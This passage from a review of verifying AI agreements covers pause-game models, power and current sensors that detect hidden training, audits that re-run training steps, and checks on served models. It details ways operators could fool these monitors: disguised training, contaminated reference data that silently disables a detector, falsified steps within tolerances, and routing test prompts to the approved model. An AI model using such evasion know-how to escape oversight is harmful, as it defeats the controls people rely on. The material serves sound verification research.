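The 12-month window depends on the follower having much less research capacity than the leader. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at the baseline cost. At half that cost, the critical window falls to 3.45 months and an agreement becomes possible.

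If the two countries also have the same capability, a secret programme puts the cheater ahead immediately, so there is no catch-up time to measure. Gan instead asks how large a lead the cheater needs for it to be decisive. Suppose a decisive lead equals the progress a country would make in 12 months at full speed from the start of the pause. After a year in which research is paused but compute grows, a secret programme makes the same amount of progress in seven months.

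| Lead that is decisive (months of full-speed progress) | Last date at which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| 6 | never |
| 9 | month 5.7 |
| 12 | month 12.4 |
| 18 | month 22.8 |

The same calculation applies to a leader that cheats. The main example fixes the leader's window at 12 months throughout the pause, although the leader's compute grows too. If a 12-month lead is decisive and the leader's window shrinks as its compute grows, the agreement ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. In Gan's example, the follower's own research is worth what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. The United States and China may well be closer to each other than that.

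### If some findings are false

Gan assumes that every finding is truthful, so a complying country never faces an accusation. Suppose instead, as an illustration, that false findings arrive at a rate of 1% a month for 12 months, and that each one restarts the race. The chance of at least one false finding is about 11%, and a restart reduces each country's payoff from 2.5 to 1.0, so the expected loss per country is 0.11 × 1.5, or about 0.17.

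That is small compared with the initial monitoring cost of 0.86, but it comes out of the same gain of 1.5, so the countries would accept a monitoring cost of at most 1.33 instead of 1.5. Even if deterrence needed no more monitoring than before, the critical window would lengthen to about 7.8 months and the last supportable date would move from month 18.9 to about month 15. A false-finding rate of 5% a month, like test A's, would cost 0.68 over the year. The agreement could not start at that rate, because monitoring and false findings together would cost slightly more than the gain from cooperation.

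A government might also doubt a finding that is true. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* studies two labs that each have private evidence of danger and can choose whether to share it. Even strong evidence from one lab may not lead to joint action if the other suspects it of exaggerating to slow its rival down. Selective disclosure makes this worse because it damages trust in the evidence the labs share. In Gan's game, the finding is public and everyone believes it, which in practice would require a verifier that both countries trusted.

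### How much depends on the payoffs

None of the three papers estimates its payoffs from data, and small changes in the assumed values can reverse the conclusions. In the illustration of Fudenberg and Koh's deployment lag, with a disaster rate of 0.07, raising the reward for a firm's own progress (α) from 0.20 to 0.22 cuts the longest tolerable lag from 4.7 units to 2.4. At 0.24, no lag is tolerable. If safety research advances at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the longest tolerable lag rises to nearly 14. A negotiator would have to know these numbers very precisely to set a safe reporting deadline, and firms would have good reason to misstate them.

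The harmful effect of transparency in *Racing to Ruin* also depends on the values chosen for the model. In the published example, it occurs only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at between about 7% and 12%. Firms can cooperate at such low levels of trust because a safe future is worth much more than a race. If the race were less dangerous, they would need more trust, and transparency could do harm over a different range. The example shows that faster news can prevent a joint stop, but not that this is likely between actual AI companies.

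In Gan's game, a country that breaks out alone faces a 20% risk of catastrophe. If that risk were 12%, breaking out would be worth 3.6 instead of 3.2, the critical window would be 9.9 months, and the agreement would end at about month 7. The game's risks are much lower than those in the scenario from which the window is taken, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. With that scenario's risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to restart it would not be credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement ends almost immediately.

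Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first if it waits out the full 36 months and then restarts. If only the first arrival at that level mattered, the follower would have nothing to gain from cheating. The benefits of a pause depend on a similar assumption. A 24-month joint pause reduces the chance of catastrophe to 7% if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's programme, but only to 79% if it can't.

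Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, so racing directly reduces safety work. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. Under the first model, a verifier would want to check how much each firm spends on safety, but this spending plays no part in the second.

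The finding that the window shrinks is less sensitive to the payoffs, because it follows from growing compute and a fixed gap. It holds in every variant Gan tries that has a window at all. How fast the window shrinks depends on quantities that inspectors could partly measure, such as the number of chips each country adds. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the last supportable date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9. If an agreement also limited the growth of compute, the window would shrink more slowly, since the follower's secret programme would have fewer new chips to use.

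## Experiments on detecting training from power and current

The economic models assume that a finding of cheating is always correct, but real instruments make mistakes. Four studies from 2026 measured how often errors occur in telling training from permitted work by the electricity that AI chips draw, or by similar physical readings. Each study also tested training that an operator had tried to disguise.

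### Why training has a rhythm

A large training run divides its work among thousands of chips that must stay in step. In each cycle, every chip processes its share of the data at high power, then exchanges results with the others so that they all update the model in the same way. The chips draw less power while they communicate. The cycle repeats about once a second. In the published measurements behind Kimpson and colleagues' model, computing fills 55–80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% during communication.

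Inference servers run independently of one another, without the shared rhythm of training. A chatbot service also adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. If 10,000 chips fluctuate independently, most of the changes cancel out and their combined swing is only about 100 times that of one chip, compared with 10,000 times if they rise and fall together.

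Power draw varies less when training runs on a single chip, which has no others to wait for. On one fully loaded Nvidia A100, the training cycle changed the power draw by only about 0.4%. But a fast sensor on the chip's own power supply can detect when the chip updates the model, because memory speed limits this step and the chip draws less current than during the heavy computing before it. Training also uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text, because it both runs the model and works out how to adjust it, and the second step takes twice as many operations as the first.

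### A meter at the data centre

Measurements of whole data centres are proprietary, so Kimpson and colleagues tested their detector on simulated power data. In each five-minute trace, one large job takes 90% of the AI power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The large job is either hidden training or the inference that the operator declared.

The obvious test, which looks for a peak at a single frequency, detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those whose rhythm drifted moderately. Real rhythms drift because one slow or overheating chip delays all the others. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar that cuts the trace into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each piece, and looks for a frequency that stays strong and changes only slowly from piece to piece.

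At a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window, this detector caught every run with moderate drift and 96% of those with the most drift. An approximation to the best possible test (Neyman and Pearson's) caught them all. At the detector's 96% detection rate, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 96, compared with 10 for test A. The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on only two false alarms in 200 innocent traces, and the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 3.6%.

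The meter can be simple, but it must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%, because averaging over a whole cycle removes the rhythm.

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated eight kinds of concealment at 46 settings. The detector still caught at least 95% of the training windows at 43 of them. The strongest concealment they found hid 73% of windows. It didn't slow the chips down, but a small language model trained this way needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality, or 81% more after they tuned the process. The model had only 30 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so the extra computing needed could be quite different for a frontier model.

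### Sensors at the chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took about ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI computing. A classifier sorted recordings of models it had not been trained on into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

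That accuracy does not measure how often the classifier would wrongly flag an innocent operator. Labeling every recording as training would be 55% accurate on the same data. Some errors are harmless, such as mistaking inference for non-AI work. The classifier got about 28 recordings (3%) wrong, so its false-alarm rate could be anywhere from zero, if none of them were innocent work mistaken for training, to nearly 7%, if all of them were.

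Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. When trained on three of the disguises and tested on the fourth, the classifier caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the four. For the hardest disguise, it caught between 48% and 88%, and an extra rule aimed at the model update raised this to at least 98%. They set the rule so that it added no false alarms on their own recordings, but it added some on recordings they had held back. On the four models for which they report speed, disguised training ran 28–69% slower, taking 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

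In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their classifier was 98.2% accurate on 30-second windows. It caught 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 32. If 1% of the windows at a site contained hidden training, only about a quarter of the flags would be correct.

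Rahman and Tajdari alternately improved the disguises and the classifier over five rounds. New disguises often defeated the existing classifier, but once it had learned from examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. Its results on unfamiliar disguises are therefore more informative. It caught 92% of these on average across 20 families of disguise, but only 42.6% for the hardest family, whose designers had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Disguised training spread over several chips was much easier to detect, with at least 99.6% caught. This is encouraging because frontier training needs thousands of chips, but the largest machine they tested had only eight.

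These figures assume that nobody can falsify the readings. The operator's own software reports them, so a verifier would need tamper-resistant hardware that does not exist yet. The verifier can own an external sensor, but someone has to attach one to every monitored chip. Using both the chip's readings and external measurements could help. Rahman and Tajdari also measured a desktop computer's power at the wall socket and found that some of the disguises drew an extra 100 watts or more outside the AI chip, which the chip's own readings did not include.

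### Comparing the current with a recorded reference

Both classifiers learn what training looks like, so they may miss training that is disguised in an unfamiliar way. The detector in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead learns only from recordings of declared work and flags anything that differs from them.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 running a small model of 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and idling. Kimpson used some recordings to train the detector on normal patterns and a separate set to choose the alarm threshold. The detector then flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows of hidden training under each of five types of disguise, none of which it had been trained on. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of text-generation windows and 0.1% of idle windows.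 But the disguises were not designed to defeat this detector, and they did not include the one that had worked best against the earlier classifiers.

The method depends on a complete and honest reference. When Kimpson left idling out of both sets of recordings, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, which an inspector would notice at once. But when idling was missing only from the recordings used to learn normal patterns, the idle recordings in the set used to choose the threshold raised it so high that the detector missed all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to be working. Contaminating the reference with a small amount of training can cause the same unnoticed failure.

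An inspector would therefore have to supervise the recording and occasionally run known training to check that the alarm still works. Running known training would have exposed the silent failure with the idle recordings, because the faulty detector flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. This test can miss other failures, since a detector may flag ordinary training but not disguised training. The recordings also need to span several days, because a detector whose reference came from a few minutes of text generation flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

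Reference data can also come from training runs, which would help confirm that a declared training run took place. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* tested a detector fitted only to Llama training runs. The detector classified Qwen training as similar to those runs and inference as different. This experiment also used a single chip.

### From windows to runs

Judged one window at a time, innocent work would set off this many false flags a day:

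| Study | Window | Innocent windows flagged | False flags a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues, per data centre | 5 minutes | 1% | 3 |
| Rahman and Tajdari, per chip | 30 seconds | 3.06% | 88 |
| Kimpson, generating text, per chip | 5 seconds | 0.6% | 104 |
| Kimpson, idle, per chip | 5 seconds | 0.1% | 17 |

At Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate, 10,000 chips running only permitted workloads would produce about 880,000 false flags a day, so a verifier has to combine results from many measurement windows before accusing anyone.

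Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only if it flags three of five consecutive windows. A new five-second window starts every second, so each shares four seconds with the next, and a one-second disturbance falls within five windows and could set off the alarm by itself. If the windows were independent, a 0.6% error rate would lead to at most about one false alarm every five days. Because they overlap, the real rate has to be measured, and Kimpson had little data. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, nearly all of it idle time. It raised none during text generation, but that lasted only 28 minutes, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour, or about 150 a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one a month, the monitor would have to run for three months without an alarm.

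The monitor detected all 188 hidden episodes, some as short as five seconds, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 of them, an alarm was already active when the episode began.

Kimpson and colleagues combine their five-minute windows with an anytime-valid test, in which a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the operator's compliance. They compare each window's score with those of 5,000 innocent windows. If a fraction p of the innocent windows score at least as high, the test multiplies the gambler's money by 1/(2√p). A score in the top 1% multiplies it by at least 5, while a middle-ranking score cuts it by about 30%. The test raises an alarm when the money reaches $1,000, which limits the chance of a false accusation to 0.1%. The most extreme score multiplies the money by about 35, so two such windows, or ten minutes of observation, are enough for an alarm. In 2,000 simulated innocent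 days, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with the 0.1% limit.

Against the strongest concealment, the test detected 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Detection within a day could be fast enough, because a run of 10^24 operations on 10,000 chips, which normally takes three days, would take nearly six if concealment requires 93% more computing.

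These results are worse than the average for single windows suggests, because a run's typical rhythm stays the same all day and some rhythms are much easier to hide than others. The detector flags 27% of windows under this concealment, or about 78 a day. If every window had the same independent chance of a flag, almost no run would last a day undetected. But the detector flagged some runs in nearly every window and others in 2% or fewer, barely more than for an innocent facility. The test would probably never catch 25 of the 200 runs, however long the monitoring lasted, because the gambler's money does not grow on average for those runs.

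Dependence between windows can also lead to false accusations. If a verifier accuses an operator after ten flagged windows in a day, and errors are independent with a 1% false-alarm rate, it would accuse an innocent operator on fewer than 0.1% of days. But if each disturbance lasts an hour and causes errors in all 12 windows in that hour, it would accuse the operator on about 21% of days, even though the average rate is still 1% per window. The anytime-valid test has the same weakness. A steady disturbance that puts every window in the top 1% would set off the alarm within 25 minutes. The test's 0.1% limit holds in the simulation because the errors there are close to independent.

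### Innocent work that looks like training

Some false alarms are systematic, and longer observation would only make the verifier more confident in them. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that do not train a model but have a regular cycle, including a repetitive non-AI calculation and inference requests that arrive at regular intervals. They tried three detection rules, each with a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary inference. Every rule flagged all five loads as training in at least 97% of traces.

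This could happen in practice. On a real A100, they found that the chip's power controller produced a cycle that repeated 0.31–0.45 times per second, within the range that the detector searches. This may matter less in a large facility, where the chips' controllers would not be in step. Inference on large batches of stored requests could also have a training-like rhythm. Gravitational-wave physicists keep lists of frequencies at which their instruments produce false signals, and a verifier could do the same for each data centre, but the detector would then miss any training at the exempted frequencies. An agreement might also permit small training runs, which would have a genuine training rhythm.

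The 1% false-alarm rate depends on what counts as ordinary inference. Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of inference power, which they have not checked against real measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded inference only during prompt processing, not during text generation, which is a large part of what a chatbot service does.

Kimpson rebuilt both versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published recordings to test how well they handle innocent work from another source. The version built with examples of disguised training caught all three hidden runs in one group of tests but also flagged every window of innocent prompt reading. The version built without those examples flagged only 2.4% of the same windows but completely missed one of the three hidden runs. The rebuilt classifiers were less accurate than the originals and the sensors were different, so the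 published versions might do better. However, a verifier could not have predicted these errors from Gargiulo and Kulp's data.

Kimpson's reference method avoids the problem only if the operator declares all its innocent work. On the test day, the monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time that undeclared non-AI computing was running. These alarms were correct, because the work was undeclared, but they were not evidence of training.

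### How much computing a meter can miss

To enforce a ceiling on training, the verifier also needs to know how large a run is. Every operation uses energy, so the verifier could try to estimate this from total electricity use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much computing could stay hidden even if the meter were perfect.

Operations do not all use the same amount of energy. On an A100, measured energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation in a single number format, depending mostly on the numbers involved. The chip's power without any declared work also varied, and was assumed to lie between about 60 and 101 watts. To avoid false accusations, a verifier has to accept the highest total energy that honest work could use. If the declared work used less, the difference could have powered hidden work.

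In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the chip runs some other formats faster. A real operator might not reach this upper limit, but one constructed schedule hid at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity. With the most additional information considered, including the ability to re-run the declared work under the same conditions, the limit falls to 0.059.

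The difference matters at the scale of a data centre. If the same fractions applied to 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 0.41 of their capacity over a month would be about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. At 0.059, the hidden work would be at most 6 × 10^23 operations, which is below the ceiling but 60 times the draft's threshold for requiring approval and monitoring.

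## Experiments on checking declared training and served models

Electricity readings can suggest that a chip is training a model, but they can't show whether it is doing the training run the operator declared. To find out, a verifier can re-run part of the job and compare the result with the operator's records. If the finished model answers questions from the public, the verifier can also compare its answers with those of the declared model. Researchers tested both kinds of check in 2025 and 2026.

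### Re-running part of a training run

A verifier can calculate what state a training run should be in after one step (one update of the model) if it has the data for that step and the run's complete state beforehand. The complete state includes the model's parameters, the running averages that affect the size of the next update, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator.

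Jia and colleagues proposed a check of this kind, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. The operator saved intermediate states of the model, and the verifier re-ran some of the stretches of training between them, prioritizing those where the model had changed most. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed using the idea in agreements on large training runs. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training, and inspectors would check it against the developer's training records. The same year, Fang and colleagues found serious weaknesses in proof-of-learning. Because it accepted small differences between the original run and the re-run, an operator could build up unwanted changes within that tolerance.

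Newer systems keep the basic procedure but change how the verifier selects and compares the records. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, apply it to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further:

1. Before training, the client and the operator fix the starting model, the data and the settings.
2. At every step, the operator records figures such as the size of the adjustment and computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the record. Every few steps, it also saves the complete state.
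3. When training ends, the operator hands over a seal, which combines all the fingerprints.
4. The auditor draws steps at random. For each one, it loads the last state saved before that step, re-runs the training from there and compares the results with the records.

The seal shows that nobody has changed the records since they were sealed, but not that they are true. The auditor has to draw the steps at random after the sealing, because an operator that knew the selection in advance could carry out only those steps honestly. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, also advise against checking during training, since the operator may learn where the checks tend to fall. However, waiting until the end lengthens the observation lag.

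Xia and colleagues tried the procedure on a 100-step run of a model with 7 billion parameters, in which they had falsified three steps. The auditor drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth. The operator had reported an adjustment of zero for that step, but the re-run gave 0.085. The audit then stopped, having taken 145 seconds, while the training itself took 363 seconds. Targeted checks caught the other two falsified steps, and a run with no falsified steps passed.

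### How many checks are enough

If k of N records are false and the verifier checks s of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s)/C(N, s),

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s records from N. Jin and colleagues give the example of 1,000 blocks of work, 100 of them falsified. Checking only 10 detects the cheating with a probability of about 65%. The result depends mainly on the share of false records, so 10 checks would do almost as well with a million blocks if a tenth of them were false. To reach 95%, the verifier would need about 29 checks.

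Whether a given probability deters cheating depends on the penalty. Xia and colleagues assume that a cheater gains G if it escapes detection and loses Λ if it doesn't. Cheating has a negative expected value if PΛ > (1 − P)G, so the penalty has to be more than (1 − P)/P times the gain. For a run of 200 steps:

| Falsified steps | Detection probability with 10 checks | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain | Checks needed for 90% detection |
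|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 | 180 |
| 5 | 23% | 3.4 | 74 |
| 10 | 41% | 1.45 | 41 |

These multiples assume that a cheater loses its gain when caught. If it keeps the gain, for instance because it has already used the model, the multiples rise to 20, 4.4 and 2.4. In the repeated game used for tests A and B, with a discount factor of 0.9, a party loses 18 times the gain from cheating once if the agreement ends for good. That loss is ample to deter a party from falsifying five or ten steps, but slightly too small to deter it from falsifying one.

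The chance of finding a single false record equals the share of records checked. In a run of 100,000 steps, 10 checks would have a 0.01% chance of finding it, so the penalty would have to be about 10,000 times the gain from cheating to deter it. Checking later steps may not reveal the false record, because those steps can follow correctly from the altered state.

Whether checking a sample of blocks is enough depends on what the operator promised. An operator saves almost no computing by skipping one step, but altering the model once might be enough to change its behaviour. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of blocks would have a 99.3% chance of detecting an operator that skipped half the training steps, and an 87.3% chance of detecting one that skipped a quarter. An operator that altered a tenth of the parameters at a single step could confine the change to one block, and checking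 half of all blocks would then have only a 50% chance of detecting it.

Spot checks are better suited to compute limits than to promises about a model's behaviour. To pass off 4% of a data centre's capacity as declared work, an operator might have to invent about 4% of its records. If each record covered the same amount of computing, 57 random checks would have a 90% chance of finding at least one invented record.

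Xia and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of checks by devoting 80% of them to the 15% of steps whose reported figures looked most unusual. In 200-step runs with five falsified steps, this cut the checks needed for 90% detection from 74 to 19 when the operator had used the wrong learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each adjustment). When the operator had skipped adjustments instead, the method needed 92 checks in two of the three runs and 33 in the other, because the skipped steps rarely looked unusual. The researchers also chose these numbers of checks knowing which steps were false, which a real auditor would not know. An operator could make its false reports look ordinary, so an auditor deciding where to look has to anticipate how the operator will respond, as in nuclear inspection.

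### Why honest re-runs differ

A re-run can give a different result even if the operator was honest. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums into parts and combine them in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how much other work the chips are processing. In training, each small difference also feeds into the next step.

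One solution is to make the re-run repeat every operation in the same order. Xia and colleagues did this with matching chips and software, and all 2,100 steps they re-ran on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters agreed to the last digit. The auditor can then reject any difference. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the fixed order and the record-keeping made training 13–50% slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, an honest run passed all 29 complete audits, and all nine audits of falsified runs ended in rejection. But the 29 audits all examined the same run, so they give little information about how often a hardware fault would make an honest operator fail.

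Rival states may be unwilling or unable to use identical machines. The verifier then has to accept some difference in results, and any tolerance tight enough to be useful will occasionally reject honest work. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They re-ran honest training on ten types of chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, and set the tolerance from the largest differences they saw. Their test compares gradients, which give the direction and size of the next adjustment to the parameters, rather than the parameters themselves.

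With a tolerance based on the first 100 steps, the test wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of the next 3,000 honest steps in each of seven set-ups. Su and colleagues then tripled the tolerance and ran the test on sets of 1,000 stretches of training, each including 200 that they had falsified in one of four ways. The test rejected every falsified stretch and no honest ones. But when they applied a tripled tolerance from one dataset to another, the test rejected up to 1.1% of honest stretches.

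These rates add up because an operator fails the audit if any of the selected stretches fails. Su and colleagues assume a false-rejection rate of 0.5% for the entire audit, and one of their recommended designs checks 25 stretches. If errors were independent and each honest stretch had a 1.1% chance of failing, an honest operator would fail 24% of such audits. At 0.055%, the average in their tests of reusing a tolerance, the operator would fail 1.4%. A verifier could avoid some of these failures by re-running a rejected stretch on the operator's type of chip before accusing the operator.

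False rejections also raise the penalty needed for deterrence. Su and colleagues include them in their formula for the deposit an operator must pay in advance. If P is the chance that a cheater fails the audit, η is the chance that an honest operator fails it, and a cheater keeps what it saved, the total loss on failing must exceed the saving divided by P − η. The same difference determined the size of fines under noisy monitoring. With a detection probability of 5%, the loss must exceed 20 times the saving if there are no false rejections, about 22 times if their rate is 0.5%, and 100 times if it is 4%. If the false rejection rate is also 5%, no penalty deters cheating, because honest and dishonest operators fail equally often.

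A wider tolerance reduces false rejections but lets a cheater make larger changes. Su and colleagues tested the largest changes that would still pass the check, choosing them to alter particular outputs. With 2,000 steps between saved states, a check on the overall distance between parameters, similar to proof-of-learning, let through changes that altered the targeted output of a language model in every case. The gradient check let through no changes that altered the targeted output. This is good evidence that the gradient check stops the attacks they tried, though a different attack might do better.

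Jin and colleagues also use a tolerance, but they do the re-run inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the operator's own computer. The client learns only whether the check passed and never sees the model, which could make such audits more acceptable to rival companies or states. Recording the evidence slowed the training of two language models by 11–36%. Jin and colleagues argue that false rejections are unlikely because harmful changes to the parameters were orders of magnitude larger than rounding errors, but they do not report a false-rejection rate from repeated honest audits.

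All three studies concern fine-tuning of models with at most 14 billion parameters. None tested a run spread over thousands of chips, where saving and re-running the complete state would be a much larger task.

### Comparing a served model with the declared one

Once a model is in use, the verifier can check its answers instead of its training, but the same rounding problem arises. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model gave 80 different answers to the same question in 1,000 runs, even though it was set to always choose the most likely word. An operator could force identical answers by always doing the arithmetic in the same order, but according to *LLM-42* (2026), this gives up much of the parallel processing that makes AI chips fast.

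Karvonen and colleagues instead measure how far an answer departs from what the declared model would have produced. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible token, and the software adds random numbers to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the operator uses an agreed seed (the starting value that determines the random numbers), the verifier can reproduce those numbers. The verifier then runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model to find which token that copy would have chosen at each point.

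In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched. When a token didn't match, the two candidates usually had nearly equal scores. The verifier therefore averages the score differences over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than in honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with about a million tokens for each configuration. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per batch of tokens, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish the declared model almost perfectly from a version compressed to save computing. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

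The result depends on which differences count as honest. For the largest of the three models, one standard software package produced differences about as large as those from a mild form of compression, so Karvonen and colleagues excluded that package from their main comparison. Even without it, the test could not reliably detect the smallest changes when the operator and verifier used different chips. An agreement would have to specify which hardware and software an operator may use, or its parties would have to accept that they cannot enforce it against small changes.

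If the operator also provides compressed readings from inside the model, two tokens are enough to detect the compressed version. But such readings show only that the declared model processed the text, not that it wrote it. The readings can also be too imprecise to rule out deliberate manipulation. Jin and colleagues found that in bfloat16, a number format widely used for AI, changes that alter an answer could be as small as the rounding errors, and they recommend checking answers in the more precise float32 format.

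An outsider often sees only the text of the answers and can't control the random numbers used to generate them. Honest providers also use different settings, which make the text more or less predictable. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that a provider may use a different model for only some requests, and advises verifiers to send questions that look like ordinary traffic.

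*API-TAIL* (2026) offers a test for this situation. The verifier measures how surprising each answer would be if the declared model had written it, adjusts for the provider's overall settings, and counts the answers that still look unusual. Across 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate per 200-request audit never exceeded 6.9%. When 10% of answers came from another model, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases, with a median of 99%. An adapted version of the rank-based test detected none of the substitutions in the two settings where the researchers compared the two tests.

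The test was worst at detecting an earlier version of the declared model, supplied by the model's own developer. In one setting, it never detected this version at a 10% share and detected it only 7% of the time at a 25% share. This is a serious gap for an agreement that requires a company to use an approved version and not a slightly different one. At the highest false-alarm rate, 6.9%, a service audited monthly would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm a year, assuming errors are independent.

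### Noticing a silent change

These tests require a copy of the declared model, which a company may refuse to hand over. A verifier without one can still check whether the model has changed since an earlier date. If evaluators collect reference answers when they approve a model, later answers should follow the same pattern as long as the model is unchanged.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes in served models using the probabilities that some services report for each possible token. They sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (particular models offered by particular providers) and compared the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. No provider confirmed any of them, so the number of false alarms is unknown. Two of the providers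 they contacted declined to give details, and two did not answer. The method also works only where a provider reports the probabilities. In a separate survey, 23% of endpoints did.

A newer method, from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's text output. It starts by finding prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. With randomness set to its minimum, the model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it gives sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can make one of the two stop appearing.

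One answer can also be missing by chance. If two tokens are equally likely, three samples all give the same one 25% of the time, and ten samples do so only 0.2% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues took three samples a day but usually combined five prompts, and counted a change only if the difference lasted at least four days. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight changes. One matched a public notice that the provider had replaced the model with an entirely different one. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year, so a verifier could afford to monitor thousands.

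An alarm of this kind is a reason to investigate, not evidence of a violation, because new chips or software can change the answers too. A provider might recognise the test questions and send them to the approved model while serving other users a different one.

### Work that nobody declared

Re-running can test only the records that an operator submits. An operator could carry out its declared training while training a forbidden model on other chips, and it would still pass every check. Xia and colleagues point out that a successful audit also does not establish how much computing the operator used. If a job finished sooner than its records implied, the chips could have done something else in the remaining time. A verifier therefore still needs compute accounting, based on physical sensors or companies' compute reports.

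*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building part of this accounting into the chips. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that signs statements about the chip's work. Together, these chips could show that nobody had used them to train a model above an agreed size. Engineers would still have to solve several technical problems to secure the design, and it would not cover computing on ordinary chips.

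To check a model that only a company's own staff use, a verifier would need internal records of prompts and answers, with fingerprints made at the time. The verifier could then test a random sample of the records with a method like the one Karvonen and colleagues developed. But the sample would miss any use that the company kept out of the records.

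## How people and cartels behave under noisy monitoring

Accurate detectors are of little use if the parties respond badly to alarms. Game theorists have worked out which responses would keep fully rational parties cooperating, but governments and companies may behave differently. The closest evidence of how they would respond comes from laboratory games, in which students play for small sums, and from the records of cartels, whose members had a lot of money at stake.

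### Accidental defections in the laboratory

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma at a Harvard laboratory. In each round, a player could cooperate, paying 2 points to give the other player a larger benefit, or defect, paying nothing. In the main sessions, the computer reversed one choice in eight at random. Both players saw the resulting moves, but neither knew whether the other had intended them. Each game lasted eight rounds on average, and then players changed partners.

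The benefit was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times the cost, depending on the session. At 1.5, constant defection is the only equilibrium, while the higher ratios also allow cooperative equilibria. The table covers the last four games of each session, when the players had some experience. Leniency means continuing to cooperate after the other player's first apparent defection, and forgiveness means returning to cooperation after punishing.

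| Benefit relative to cost | Cooperation, all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness | Players who always defected (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | under 30% | 15% | 29% |
| 2 | 49% | 63% | 18% | 17% |
| 2.5 | 61% | 67% | 33% | 14% |
| 4 | 59% | 66% | 32% | 23% |

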